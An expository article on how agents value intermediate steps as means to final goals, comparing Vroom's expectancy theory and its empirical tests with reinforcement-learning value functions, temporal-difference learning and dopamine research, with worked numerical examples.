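# How learned agents value subgoals as means to final outcomes

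## Means, ends and the value of a state

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on what they lead to, such as a person planning a trip, a chess program or a robot carrying a parcel. The outcome that matters to the agent is often several steps away. A chess program receives no reward until the game ends, and a parcel counts as delivered only at the door. To choose between actions before then, the agent has to rank some intermediate situations above others.

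Two fields have worked out in detail how such a ranking can arise. Work psychologists developed expectancy theory, in which a person values a step by its believed connection with later outcomes (its "instrumentality"). Computer scientists developed reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their work bears on whether agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, as the thesis of instrumental convergence holds. Both fields start from the old distinction between means and ends.

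### Wanting something for what it leads to

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on how planners keep track of their goals, opens with a shopper who wants chocolate. The shopper pockets the car keys because they open the car, which can get to a supermarket that sells chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the store, the shopper takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza by telephone. The shopper likes chocolate as much as before but no longer believes the keys will help get it, and so has no reason to carry them.

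In this story, eating chocolate is a terminal goal, an outcome that the agent values for its own sake. Having the keys, sitting in the car and reaching the store are subgoals. Arbital's *Instrumental*, an entry in an online reference work, defines a subgoal as an event that an agent tries to bring about in order to bring about some other goal. An event's instrumental value is the value it has because of what it leads to. A chain of subgoals can be any length. Here, the agent gets the keys to use the car, uses the car to reach the store, and goes to the store to get chocolate.

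Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value that a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Philosophers usually want to know what really is good, whereas a terminal goal in the sense used here is only a fact about some agent. It may be bad or trivial, as when a machine has the terminal goal of stacking bricks.

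Yudkowsky also gives a numerical example. A person whose sister has pneumonia believes that she will live with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and here it is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3, so the person gives the drug. If the person instead believed that penicillin lowered her chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.3, withholding it would have the higher expected utility by the same margin, although the utilities of the outcomes would be unchanged. For a fixed set of terminal goals, instrumental value therefore depends entirely on beliefs about what causes what.

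A terminal goal can be outweighed by other terminal goals without becoming a means. If the sister's recovery would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the person would presumably withhold the penicillin, so her survival, like a means, may seem to have value only when its consequences are acceptable. Yudkowsky deals with this by letting an "outcome" cover the whole course of events. Recovery followed by the end of the world is then a single, terrible outcome, but her survival can still contribute directly to its utility.

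A scheme this simple has no subgoals, because each action leads straight to a final outcome with some probability. A plan of many steps would have to count as a single action, and the number of such plans grows exponentially with their length. The planner can use subgoals once it represents the chain of events. If being in the car leads to the supermarket however one got into the car, the planner can first decide on being in the car and then look for a way in. On Yudkowsky's account, instrumental value is this kind of shortcut in a calculation, and it holds only as far as the regularity behind it. That regularity doesn't cover every way of getting into the car, such as ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

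An agent therefore does not need to value its means separately. Yudkowsky argues that a creature built only to maximise its number of descendants would eat for the sake of those descendants, and that it is a mistake to think it would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. This assumes a planner that already knows where eating leads. A learner has to find that out, and an account of a learner must describe the intermediate steps in more detail.

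### States, policies, reward and value

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation as a state, which includes everything that bears on what can happen next. Sitting in a car and sitting in a car with no door are different states because they have different prospects, even if a careless planner gives them the same label. In each state the agent takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. A policy may involve chance, as when a robot takes one route on four trips out of ten and another on the rest.

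Reward is the number that the agent receives on reaching a state, and it says how good that state is in itself. It plays the part that utility played in the penicillin case, except that rewards can arrive at any point along the way and the agent adds them up. Value is the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards, given how it will behave. For a task that comes to an end, the value of a state s under a policy π is

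V(s) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ | start in s, follow π]

Here R₁ is the reward for the next state the agent reaches, R₂ is the reward for the state after that, and Rₙ is the last reward before the task ends. E is the expected value, which is the average of the total rewards from every way things might go from s, with each total weighted by its probability.

Many writers also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each further step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the sum. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no end. For endless tasks, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, instead measure the value of a state by how far the rewards that follow exceed or fall short of the best long-run average the agent could achieve. They also include the starting state's own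 reward, which the formula above leaves out, but this makes no difference when that reward is zero.

Many tasks have a simpler reward structure, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds at the end and 0 otherwise. Each run's total reward is then 1 or 0, and the average total across runs is the share of runs that succeed. The value of a state is therefore the probability of success from that state.

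In *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), a chess player receives a reward of 1 for a winning state, −1 for a losing state and 0 for every other arrangement of the board. A player with this reward function cares about protecting its queen only so far as that helps it win. Suppose two positions are alike except that a pawn guards the queen in the first, while in the second the opponent can capture it without losing anything in return. Neither position ends the game, so both have a reward of 0. Suppose also that the player wins 70% of games from the first position and 40% from the second, and loses the rest. With these invented percentages, the first position has a value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the second has a value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The queen's safety is valuable to this player entirely because it affects the chances of winning and losing later.

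A queen is not valuable in itself either, since giving it up sometimes forces checkmate. The state after such a sacrifice has a value close to 1 for any player who sees the mate, but a player who does not see it may well lose from the same position. This is why the definition of value includes a policy: the value of a state depends on how the agent will behave from then on. Researchers often speak of the value of a state without naming a policy, and they then usually mean its value under the best policy available.

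Reward and value also differ in how an agent obtains them. The rules of chess specify the reward of every position in a line or two. A player can't read the value of a middlegame position from the rules and has to estimate it by looking ahead or drawing on experience of similar games. Van Roy treats chess as an unusually easy case for specifying reward, because in more complex settings people find it hard to write down what they want.

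An agent has to choose its next move by value. If it considered only the reward of the next state, it would rate nearly all chess moves as equally good, and in other tasks it would reject every unpleasant step that leads to something worthwhile. But when an agent chooses by value, an observer can't easily tell whether it wants a state for its own sake or for what it leads to. Marklund and his co-authors describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she prefers the taste, eating vegetables has a high reward for her. If she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, the reward is low and the value is high. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

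The two are easy to confuse in the notation. In the penicillin example, outcomes had utilities and actions had expected utilities. Yudkowsky compares these to temperature and wind speed, which are both numbers but measure different things. In reinforcement learning, reward and value can both be numbers attached to states, so a designer can mistakenly write one where the other belongs. A designer who gave the chess program a reward for keeping its queen would be treating a value as a reward.

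### A robot, a parcel and a workshop

A small example shows how to calculate with these terms. A delivery robot carrying a parcel can drive straight to the address or stop first at a workshop, where someone fastens the parcel down properly. The stop takes time. Outcome A is that the parcel arrives intact, and outcome B is that it arrives before noon. The stop affects their probabilities as follows.

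| Outcome | Probability after a visit | Probability without a visit |
|---|---|---|
| A: parcel intact | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B: delivery before noon | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Under its current policy, the robot visits the workshop on 40% of its trips. It gets no negative reward for driving or any other step, and there is no discounting.

A and B are best thought of as the terminal goals of two otherwise identical robots. One robot receives a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives intact, and the other if the parcel arrives before noon. Neither gets any reward for being at the workshop. A parcel can arrive both intact and before noon, or neither, so the two figures in the middle column add up to 1 only by coincidence.

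Because each robot's only reward is a 1 for success, the value of the workshop is the probability of success from there:

- For outcome A, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.
- For outcome B, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

Neither sum includes the 40%, because a state's value counts only what happens from that state onwards. How often a robot goes to the workshop makes no difference once it is there. The sums also leave out the right-hand column.

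For the robot that needs an intact parcel, the workshop fits the ordinary idea of a useful step, since going there raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The other robot's figure is harder to interpret, because the workshop has a positive value for a delivery before noon even though going there cuts the chance of one from 0.6 to 0.2. How can a state have positive value for an outcome that it makes less likely, and what other measurement would show whether the visit helps?

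## How expectancy theory values a step towards a goal

A measure of whether the visit helps has to compare the robot's prospects after a visit to its prospects without one. Expectancy theory has such a measure, instrumentality, which is negative when a step makes a later outcome less likely. The evidence about the theory comes from employees and students.

### From learned expectations to Vroom's formulas

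The theory developed from research on animal learning. Edward Tolman, a psychologist who studied rats in mazes, argued that an animal learns what leads to what and acts on those expectations when it wants something. Rats that had explored a maze with no food found their way quickly once food appeared at the end, which Tolman took as evidence that they had already learned the layout. In the 1950s John Atkinson, who studied people's drive to achieve, proposed that the motivation to attempt a task depends on the expectation of success multiplied by the value of succeeding.

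Victor Vroom applied these ideas to the workplace in *Work and Motivation* (1964). He added a link from doing a task well to consequences such as a pay rise, and set out how to calculate the value of doing the task well from the value of those consequences.

Suppose an employee works overtime to finish a project on schedule, hoping for a bonus. Expectancy is how likely she thinks the overtime is to get the project finished on schedule, from 0 to 1. Instrumentality is the connection she sees between finishing on schedule and getting the bonus, from −1 to +1. Valence is the satisfaction she expects from an outcome. It is positive for outcomes that attract her, such as the bonus, and negative for those she wants to avoid, such as losing her evenings.

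Berner (1976), in *Conjoint Measurement Analysis of the Multiplicative Composition Rule Contained in Expectancy Theory*, quotes the two propositions in which Vroom combined these quantities. The first gives the valence of an outcome j from the valences of the later outcomes k:

valence of j = f( Σ [instrumentality of j for k × valence of k] )

The sign Σ means that the products for all the later outcomes are added together. The second proposition gives the "force" towards an act i, which is Vroom's term for the strength of a person's motivation to do it:

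force towards i = g( Σ [expectancy that i leads to j × valence of j] )

The person chooses the act with the strongest positive force or, if every force is negative, the weakest negative one. Vroom required only that f and g be increasing functions, so a larger sum always means a larger valence or force, but he did not specify how much larger. The calculations below use the sums themselves as the valences and forces.

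Vroom also set the instrumentality of an outcome for itself at zero. His first formula therefore has no term for how much a person likes an outcome for its own sake, and it derives an outcome's valence only from the valence of later outcomes. The chain has to end in outcomes that get their valence from another source, such as enjoyment. These correspond to rewarded states in reinforcement learning.

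### Instrumentality as a difference between two probabilities

The two ends of Vroom's scale have exact meanings, which Berner restates. At +1, the person believes that the first outcome is necessary and sufficient for the later one. At −1, the person believes that the later outcome always follows when the first is absent and is impossible when the first is present. An instrumentality of 0 means that the person sees no connection between the two. A simple formula fits all three points:

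instrumentality of j for k = P(k if j happens) − P(k if j does not happen)

If k is certain with j and impossible without it, the difference is 1 − 0 = +1. If k is impossible with j and certain without it, the difference is 0 − 1 = −1. If k is equally likely either way, the difference is 0. This formula is a reconstruction, not Vroom's own.

With the probabilities from the parcel example, the workshop's instrumentality is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 for an intact parcel (outcome A) and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for delivery before noon (outcome B). The instrumentality for outcome B accounts for the robot's better chance (0.6) of delivering before noon if it doesn't go to the workshop, which the workshop's value of 0.2 for that outcome leaves out.

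Psychologists have measured instrumentality in other ways. *Boundary Conditions and Operationalizations of Expectancy Theory Variables* (Ilgen and Peters, 1984) describes two main approaches, one of which follows Vroom and treats instrumentality as the correlation a person perceives between the first outcome and the later one. A correlation has the same meaning as Vroom's scale at both ends, but in between it depends on how often the first outcome happens. When the robot visits the workshop on 40% of its trips, the correlation between a visit and an intact parcel is about 0.30, almost the same as the difference in probabilities. If the robot went there on only 5% of trips, the correlation would drop to about 0.13, even though each visit would help just as much as before, so someone deciding on the next visit needs the difference in probabilities.

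Other researchers asked people for a single probability, such as the chance that performing well would lead to high pay. Ilgen and Peters argued that one probability can't show whether a person has a reason to perform well. If an employee sees a 0.9 chance of high pay after either good or poor work, the prospect of high pay gives them no reason to do good work. An employee who sees a 0.7 chance after good work and a 0.3 chance after poor work has more reason to do good work, although high pay is less likely. Ilgen and Peters subtracted the probability for low performance from the probability for high performance and called the result "amplitude". Amplitude is a close precedent for the difference formula.

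Ilgen and Peters did not think the difference was enough, though. Suppose good work raises two people's chances of high pay by the same amount, but to 0.8 for one and only 0.6 for the other. Ilgen and Peters expected the first person to be more motivated to do good work. That doesn't follow if both people are choosing only how well to work, since they have the same amount to gain. The level would matter if they could also leave for another job.

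To compare the measures, Ilgen and Peters gave a questionnaire to 87 students shortly before the first exam in an industrial psychology course. The students estimated the chances that an A, a B or a C would lead to each of eight outcomes, such as admission to graduate school or praise from their families. They also estimated their chances of an A after very high effort and after average effort. A motivation score built from single probabilities correlated at 0.32 with exam marks. A score that combined the probabilities with the differences correlated at 0.41, but this improvement was not statistically significant at the 5% level, so the result only weakly supports the difference reading.

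### When a step helps one goal and harms another

Suppose that a dispatcher decides whether the robot stops at the workshop, and that the dispatcher wants the parcel to arrive both intact and before noon. If an intact parcel has a valence of 1 and delivery before noon has a valence of 0.5, the valence of a visit is

(0.3 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1

If the dispatcher cares equally about both outcomes, with a valence of 1 for each, it is

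(0.3 × 1) + (−0.4 × 1) = 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

The dispatcher has the same beliefs about the workshop in both cases, but the visit is attractive in the first and unattractive in the second. The two effects cancel out when delivery before noon has a valence of 0.75, which is the point where the visit switches between attractive and unattractive.

Under the difference formula, Vroom's sum is the satisfaction the dispatcher can expect with a visit minus what they can expect without one. In the first case, the dispatcher can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 with a visit and 0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 without one, which again gives a difference of 0.1. This works only if the satisfactions from the two outcomes add up, so it would fail for a dispatcher who had no use for an intact parcel that came late.

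If the second calculation used single probabilities instead of differences, it would give 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. A step could then never have a negative valence as long as all the later outcomes were attractive, even if it made those outcomes much less likely.

The dispatcher still has to choose whether to tell the robot to stop at the workshop. Suppose the robot visits the workshop on 40% of its trips if left alone and, because the workshop is sometimes closed, on only 90% if told to stop there. When a visit has a valence of +0.1, the force towards giving the instruction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the force towards leaving the robot alone is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the dispatcher gives the instruction. When the valence is −0.1, the forces are −0.09 and −0.04, so the dispatcher leaves the robot alone. Expectancy can be a plain probability here because the dispatcher already compares the two acts.

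Arie Kruglanski and colleagues' goal-systems theory describes how people connect goals with the means to them. In this theory, a counterfinal means serves a particular goal but damages others, while a multifinal means serves several goals at once. The visit to the workshop is a counterfinal means for this dispatcher whether the sum comes out positive or negative.

*Beyond Goal Commitment* (Bélanger, Schumpe and colleagues, 2016) reports five studies of how people judge multifinal and counterfinal means. The more people expected to achieve their main goal, the more useful they thought multifinal means were for achieving it, and the less useful they thought counterfinal ones were. This pattern appeared first in a correlational study and then in an experiment. In later studies, people's expectations also predicted which kind of means they chose. The last study traced the effect to whether people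 cared more about how desirable an option was or how feasible it was.

A dispatcher who doubted that the parcel would survive the trip might therefore rate the workshop as more helpful than a confident dispatcher would. Expectancy and instrumentality are separate inputs in Vroom's formulas, but these findings suggest that one belief can influence the other. The findings match Vroom's terms only loosely, because Bélanger and colleagues studied people's confidence in achieving a goal rather than the chance that one act would produce one outcome.

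### How well the theory predicts what people do

Vroom meant his theory to explain which of several acts a person chooses, so a proper test compares the options open to one person. Most researchers have instead calculated one motivation score per person and checked whether people with higher scores work harder or perform better. In such a study, someone who rates everything highly gets a high score without preferring any act to another.

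In one of the between-person studies that Berner reviews, Pritchard and Sanders (1973) surveyed 146 postal employees on a training programme. The product of expectancy, instrumentality and valence had a correlation of 0.47 with the employees' own ratings of their effort, but only 0.16 with their supervisors' ratings. Valence alone correlated more strongly with both, at 0.54 and 0.22. Berner also notes that the researchers in the studies he summarises all measured instrumentality on scales with no negative values, and that only two of the studies included outcomes that people would want to avoid. Such studies could not show how people value counterfinal means, which are steps that make a later outcome less likely.

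*Assessing the predictive validity of expectancy theory for academic performance* (Permzadian and Shen, 2024) reports the main findings of a meta-analysis by Van Eerde and Thierry (1996). The parts of the theory predicted attitudes, such as preferences and intentions, better than they predicted effort, performance or actual choices. Within-person studies found higher correlations with effort and preference than between-person studies did, as Vroom's account would suggest. But Vroom's combined formulas had smaller effects than the separate ratings that went into them.

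Permzadian and Shen then ran a within-person study that followed Vroom's definitions more closely. They surveyed 302 undergraduates and analysed the 123 who later reported their final grades in four courses. For each course, the students imagined getting an A and listed up to seven consequences, good or bad. On scales from −10 to +10, they rated how satisfying each consequence would be and how far an A would raise or lower their chances of it. The second rating is close to a difference in probabilities. The students also estimated the chance that studying hard would earn them an A, and reported how many hours a week they were studying for the course.

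Permzadian and Shen compared Vroom's two formulas with simpler measures that replaced the list of consequences with students' direct ratings of how much they wanted an A. The table shows how much of the variation between a student's courses each measure explained.

| Measure | Hours of study | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Valence from Vroom's first formula | 2.8% | not significant |
| Force from Vroom's second formula | 6.3% | not significant |
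| Direct rating of desire for an A | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Expectancy × direct rating | 5.8% | 1.1% |

Vroom's formulas predicted which courses a student worked hardest on, but they left more than nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. They failed to predict grades, which is less surprising because grades also depend on ability and course difficulty. The simpler measures predicted grades even after Permzadian and Shen allowed for students' scores on the SAT, a university admissions test. They take this as support for a simpler theory without instrumentality, but the difference is slight. Within each student's courses, the force from Vroom's formula had a correlation of 0.10 with grades, compared with 0.13 for the simplified version.

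Averaging may also have counted against the full theory. Permzadian and Shen averaged the products over the consequences each student listed, so that students would not score higher just for writing a longer list. Vroom's formula adds the products, so an A that leads to five good things has more valence than an A that leads to only one of them. Averaging removes this advantage, which is a large part of what the formula implies about useful steps. The study also relied on students' own reports of their effort, grades and test scores.

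### Multiplying ratings that have no true zero

A more basic objection is that the products calculated in these studies may have no definite meaning. Multiplication makes sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as weight or probability. Many rating scales have an arbitrary zero, since a researcher can number the same seven answers from 1 to 7 or from −3 to +3.

The number at which a researcher starts the valence scale can reverse expectancy theory's prediction. Suppose a person sees a 0.9 chance of an outcome with a valence rating of 2, and a 0.5 chance of another outcome with a rating of 3. The products are 1.8 and 1.5, so the theory predicts that the person will choose the first option. If the researcher starts the scale one point lower, the same answers are scored as 1 and 2 and the products become 0.9 and 1.0, so the theory predicts the second option.

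Frank Schmidt showed in 1973 how much this can matter. According to Berner, Schmidt generated artificial data in which the product of expectancy and valence had a correlation of 0.36 with effort. By adding constants to the ratings, which is legitimate for scales of this kind, he could move the correlation anywhere from −0.27 to 0.56. In a second data set, he could move a correlation of 0.75 anywhere from −0.76 to 0.76. Schmidt got large changes by shifting the valence ratings alone, so the problem remains even though expectancy is a probability and has a true zero.

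Hackman and Porter noticed the problem in 1968 and replied that a product is useful if it predicts behaviour. Berner accepts this for an employer who only wants a forecast, but points out that most researchers were trying to find out whether the theory was true. Another answer is to use a scale with a meaningful zero. On the scale from −10 to +10 that Permzadian and Shen used, a student can take zero to mean neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. If students use it that way, a researcher can no longer move the zero, though equal steps on the scale may still not represent equal differences in satisfaction.

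Berner avoided the problem by using only people's preferences between options. If people multiply, their preferences must follow certain patterns, whatever the exact values of the quantities they multiply. For example, making a later outcome more attractive should make a step more appealing when its instrumentality is positive and less appealing when it is negative. If people add instrumentality and valence instead, a more attractive outcome always makes the step more appealing. Berner asked 13 middle managers from the Detroit area to choose between short descriptions of work situations that varied in expectancy, instrumentality and valence. Only two managers' choices fitted a rule that multiplies all three. Another five fitted a mixed rule, which multiplies instrumentality by valence and then adds expectancy. The sample is far too small to show how common each rule is.

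Other comparisons of adding and multiplying ratings have had mixed results. Hackman and Porter studied 82 telephone company employees and found that the median correlation with various measures of performance was 0.27 for multiplied ratings and 0.17 for added ratings, but their result is open to Schmidt's objection. Permzadian and Shen reached the same conclusions about every hypothesis whether they added or multiplied.

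The rule greatly affects how a person values a harmful step. If the dispatcher added instrumentality and valence, the workshop would score −0.4 + 1 = +0.6 for delivery before noon, so a step that made a wanted outcome less likely would look attractive. Under Berner's mixed rule, the product of instrumentality and valence has the right sign, but a high expectancy could outweigh it, so the dispatcher might favour a harmful step just because it was easy to bring about. Only full multiplication reliably ranks acts by how much they improve the dispatcher's prospects, and the dispatcher still needs to know the workshop's effects in advance or learn them from experience.

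## How reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier states

A delivery robot that doesn't know how the workshop affects its parcels can learn by recording, after each visit, whether the parcel arrived intact. The share of successes will settle near 0.8, which is the workshop's value for that outcome. This is a Monte Carlo method. The robot waits until a trip is over, then moves its estimate for each state along the way towards the total reward that followed that state.

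Waiting for the final outcome is a drawback when a task is long, and some tasks never end. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by adjusting each state's estimated value toward that of the next state. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the forecaster can immediately raise the forecast for days like Monday, whereas one who learned only from outcomes would have to wait until Saturday. Arthur Samuel had already used the idea in a 1959 checkers program, which compared its scores for successive positions and used the difference to adjust the earlier score.

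### The update rule

The simplest version of temporal-difference learning, TD(0), keeps a table with one estimated value V for each state. When the agent moves from state S to the next state S′ and receives reward R, it calculates a prediction error δ:

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

It then uses the error to correct the estimate for the state it has just left:

V(S) ← V(S) + αδ

The first two terms of the error, R + γV(S′), are a new estimate of the value of S. They add the reward the agent just received to its current estimate of the next state's value, discounted by γ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the error as the gap between the old estimate and this "one-step improved estimate". The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes with each update.

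*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes how an agent can then pursue reward by moving towards states with high values. A high value is enough to draw the robot to the workshop, even if nobody has labelled it a subgoal. But the robot has to try the workshop first. An agent that settles too early on whatever looks best may never take some actions, and so never learn where they lead.

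Although each update corrects one guess with another, mathematicians have proved that the values in the table converge to the true ones if the agent keeps to a fixed policy, visits every state often enough and gradually lowers its learning rate. The method can also make better use of a few observations. Suppose the robot has left the workshop eight times and delivered the parcel intact on six of those trips. On one of the two failed trips, it had reached the workshop by a new road. A Monte Carlo method gives the new road a value of 0, because the only trip that used it failed. TD(0), run repeatedly over the same records, gives it 0.75, because the new road led to the workshop and six of the eight trips from there succeeded.

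The second answer is better if the robot's prospects at the workshop don't depend on how it got there. If the new road is rough enough to damage parcels, the lower estimate may be more accurate. Yudkowsky's planner had the same limitation when it treated every way of getting into a car as equally good.

### A chain with one subgoal

Suppose every episode starts in state s, moves to a subgoal g and finishes in a final state with a reward of 1. Reaching g brings no reward. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the values of s and g both start at 0.

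In the first episode, the agent moves from s to g and receives no reward. The error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the value of s stays at 0. The agent then moves from g to the final state and receives the reward. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of g rises to 0.5.

In the second episode, g already has a value of 0.5 when the agent reaches it. The error for s is therefore 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the value of s rises to 0.25 even though the step from s to g gives no reward. The value of g then rises to 0.75. The third episode raises the value of s to 0.5 and that of g to 0.875, and with more episodes both values would approach 1.

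After the third episode, the environment stops giving the reward, with no advance signal to the agent. The table shows the values at the end of each episode, rounded to four decimal places.

| Episode | Final reward | Value of s | Value of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6875 | 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.2188 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.3906 | 0.1094 |

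In the fourth episode, the value of s rises even though the reward is gone. The agent updates s on arriving at g, which still has its old value of 0.875, so the error is 0 + 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375 and the value of s rises to 0.6875. The agent discovers that the reward is missing only on the next step, when the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875 and the value of g falls to 0.4375. The value of s starts to fall in the fifth episode, but it doesn't drop below 0.5, its value before the reward was removed, until the sixth.

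The rise happens because TD(0) passes value back only one step at a time. A Monte Carlo learner with the same values after three episodes would wait until the fourth ended with a total reward of 0, then lower the value of s to 0.25. Sutton's more general method, TD(λ), lies between the two. It also applies each error to earlier states, multiplying the correction by λ for each step back. This also speeds up learning in long chains, where TD(0) would need ten episodes before any value reached a state ten steps from the reward.

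### Stored values and recomputed values

TD(0) and Monte Carlo methods both store state values that summarise the agent's past experience. The agent looks up a state's value instead of working out again where that state leads. Researchers call such methods model-free because the agent needs no model of which states follow which.

A model-based agent calculates values from such a model. If it learns that the final state no longer gives a reward, it sets the values of g and s to 0 at once, without another trip through the chain, because g no longer leads to a reward and s leads only to g. The shopper who heard on the radio that the store's chocolate was gone did the same thing and put the car keys back. With only stored values, the shopper would have kept picking up the keys until several wasted trips had lowered the value of doing so.

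Planning helps only if the model is correct and up to date. A planner whose model still includes the missing reward will keep giving s a value of 1, and one trip without the reward may not be enough to show whether it is permanently gone. Planning also takes more computation, since the agent may have to look ahead along many possible paths at every decision.

Between the two lies the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. The agent stores how often it expects to visit each later state, and separately stores the reward of each state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines the first part as a table M, in which M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ from s onwards, with later visits discounted. The agent gets the value of a state by multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and adding up the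 results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

If f is the final state in the chain, an agent that starts in s expects to visit s, g and f once each. Their rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so the value of s is (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1. If the agent learns that f now has a reward of 0, the same sum immediately gives 0. The agent doesn't need a planner to build the table of expected visits. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that an agent can learn the table by using temporal differences to predict visits to each state.

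The table of visits can go out of date. Suppose a fully trained agent starts an episode at g and finds that g now leads to an empty state instead of f. It corrects its expected visits from g, but its entry for s still includes a visit to f. The next table compares the three kinds of agent when each learns of a change without passing through s again.

| What changes | Stored value of s | Value of s from successor representation | Recomputed value of s |
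|---|---|---|---|
| f stops giving a reward | stays at 1 | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |
| g stops leading to f | stays at 1 | stays at 1 | falls to 0 |

For all three agents, s originally had value only because of the reward at f. The agents differ in whether the value of s still depends on that reward after training. Researchers can study this in animals and people by changing an outcome, or the route to it, and checking whether they value the earlier steps less.

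### Cues that become rewarding

If value passes back along a chain, a cue that comes before food should become rewarding enough that an animal will learn a new action to get it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. In the 1930s, B. F. Skinner let rats hear the click of a food dispenser before they received food. He then gave them a lever that produced the click without any food, and they learned to press it.

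Second-order conditioning closely matches the chain with s and g. An experimenter first teaches an animal that cue B comes before food, and then presents cue A before cue B with no food. The animal starts to respond to A, although A has never come before food. If the pairings of A and B continue without food, the response to A grows for a while and then fades as B loses its connection with food. TD(0) produces the same pattern, for the same reason that the value of s rose and then fell in the chain.

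These experiments show that animals can value a cue for what it has led to. They also suggest that a cue eventually loses this value without the outcome, since responses fade when the food stops coming. But the animals kept encountering the cues without food, so even an animal with only stored values could have learned that the cues had become worthless.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Evidence for something like the prediction error came from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In experiments published in 1992 and 1993, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys that were learning to press a lever for apple juice. At first, many neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired instead at the light that told the monkey to press. When the researchers added another light one second earlier, to show which of two levers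 would work, the response moved to that light. If a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, many neurons fired less than usual when the juice would normally have come.

Temporal-difference learning explains all three results. Once every state in the chain has its correct value of 1, the error at the reward is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A positive error remains only when the first light comes on, because the animal can't predict that moment and its expected reward jumps from about 0 to 1. If the reward is missing, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

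Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out this interpretation in 1997. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fitted the pattern. Later researchers found similar signals in other species and tasks, and tested whether dopamine causes learning. An animal that already expects food after one cue normally learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because the food is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats, the rats learned more about the second cue, as would be expected if the stimulation acted as an extra prediction error.

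The recordings show signals moving from an outcome to the steps that lead to it. They can't show whether the value of those steps is stored or recomputed, because the lights always led to juice. In a stable task, a planner and an agent with stored values would have the same prediction errors after training.

### Findings that revise the dopamine account

Several findings don't fit the original account. If juice arrives earlier than usual, standard TD(0) predicts an extra burst of firing then and a dip at the usual time. Hollerman and Schultz found the burst in 1998 but not the dip. In 2013, other researchers reported that dopamine release in rats rose steadily as the animals approached a reward they fully expected, when the prediction error should have been near zero. Samuel Gershman showed that a temporal-difference model can produce this rise if value increases more and more steeply near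 the goal.

Dudhabhate and Costa describe more serious difficulties. Dopamine neurons differ in what they respond to, and the prediction-error pattern is clearest in those that connect the midbrain's ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. Some of the neurons react when one reward replaces another of similar value, so they seem to register what the reward is as well as how good it is. Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward, which a signal only about value can't explain. One proposal is that dopamine carries prediction errors about many features of the world, and so helps an animal build the kind of model a planner uses.

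Dopamine responses to a particular reward fall immediately when that reward loses its appeal. An animal that stored a single value for each state would have to relearn those values first. Some researchers therefore suggest that the brain keeps several sets of values. If an animal stores a place's value for food separately from its value for water, it can ignore the food value as soon as it is full. The place's overall value then depends partly on the animal's current needs, without any planning.

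A recent challenge concerns how fast animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. Nineteen mice waited about 60 seconds between a reward and the next tone, and another 19 waited about 600 seconds. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, so the first had 50 trials a day and the second had 6.

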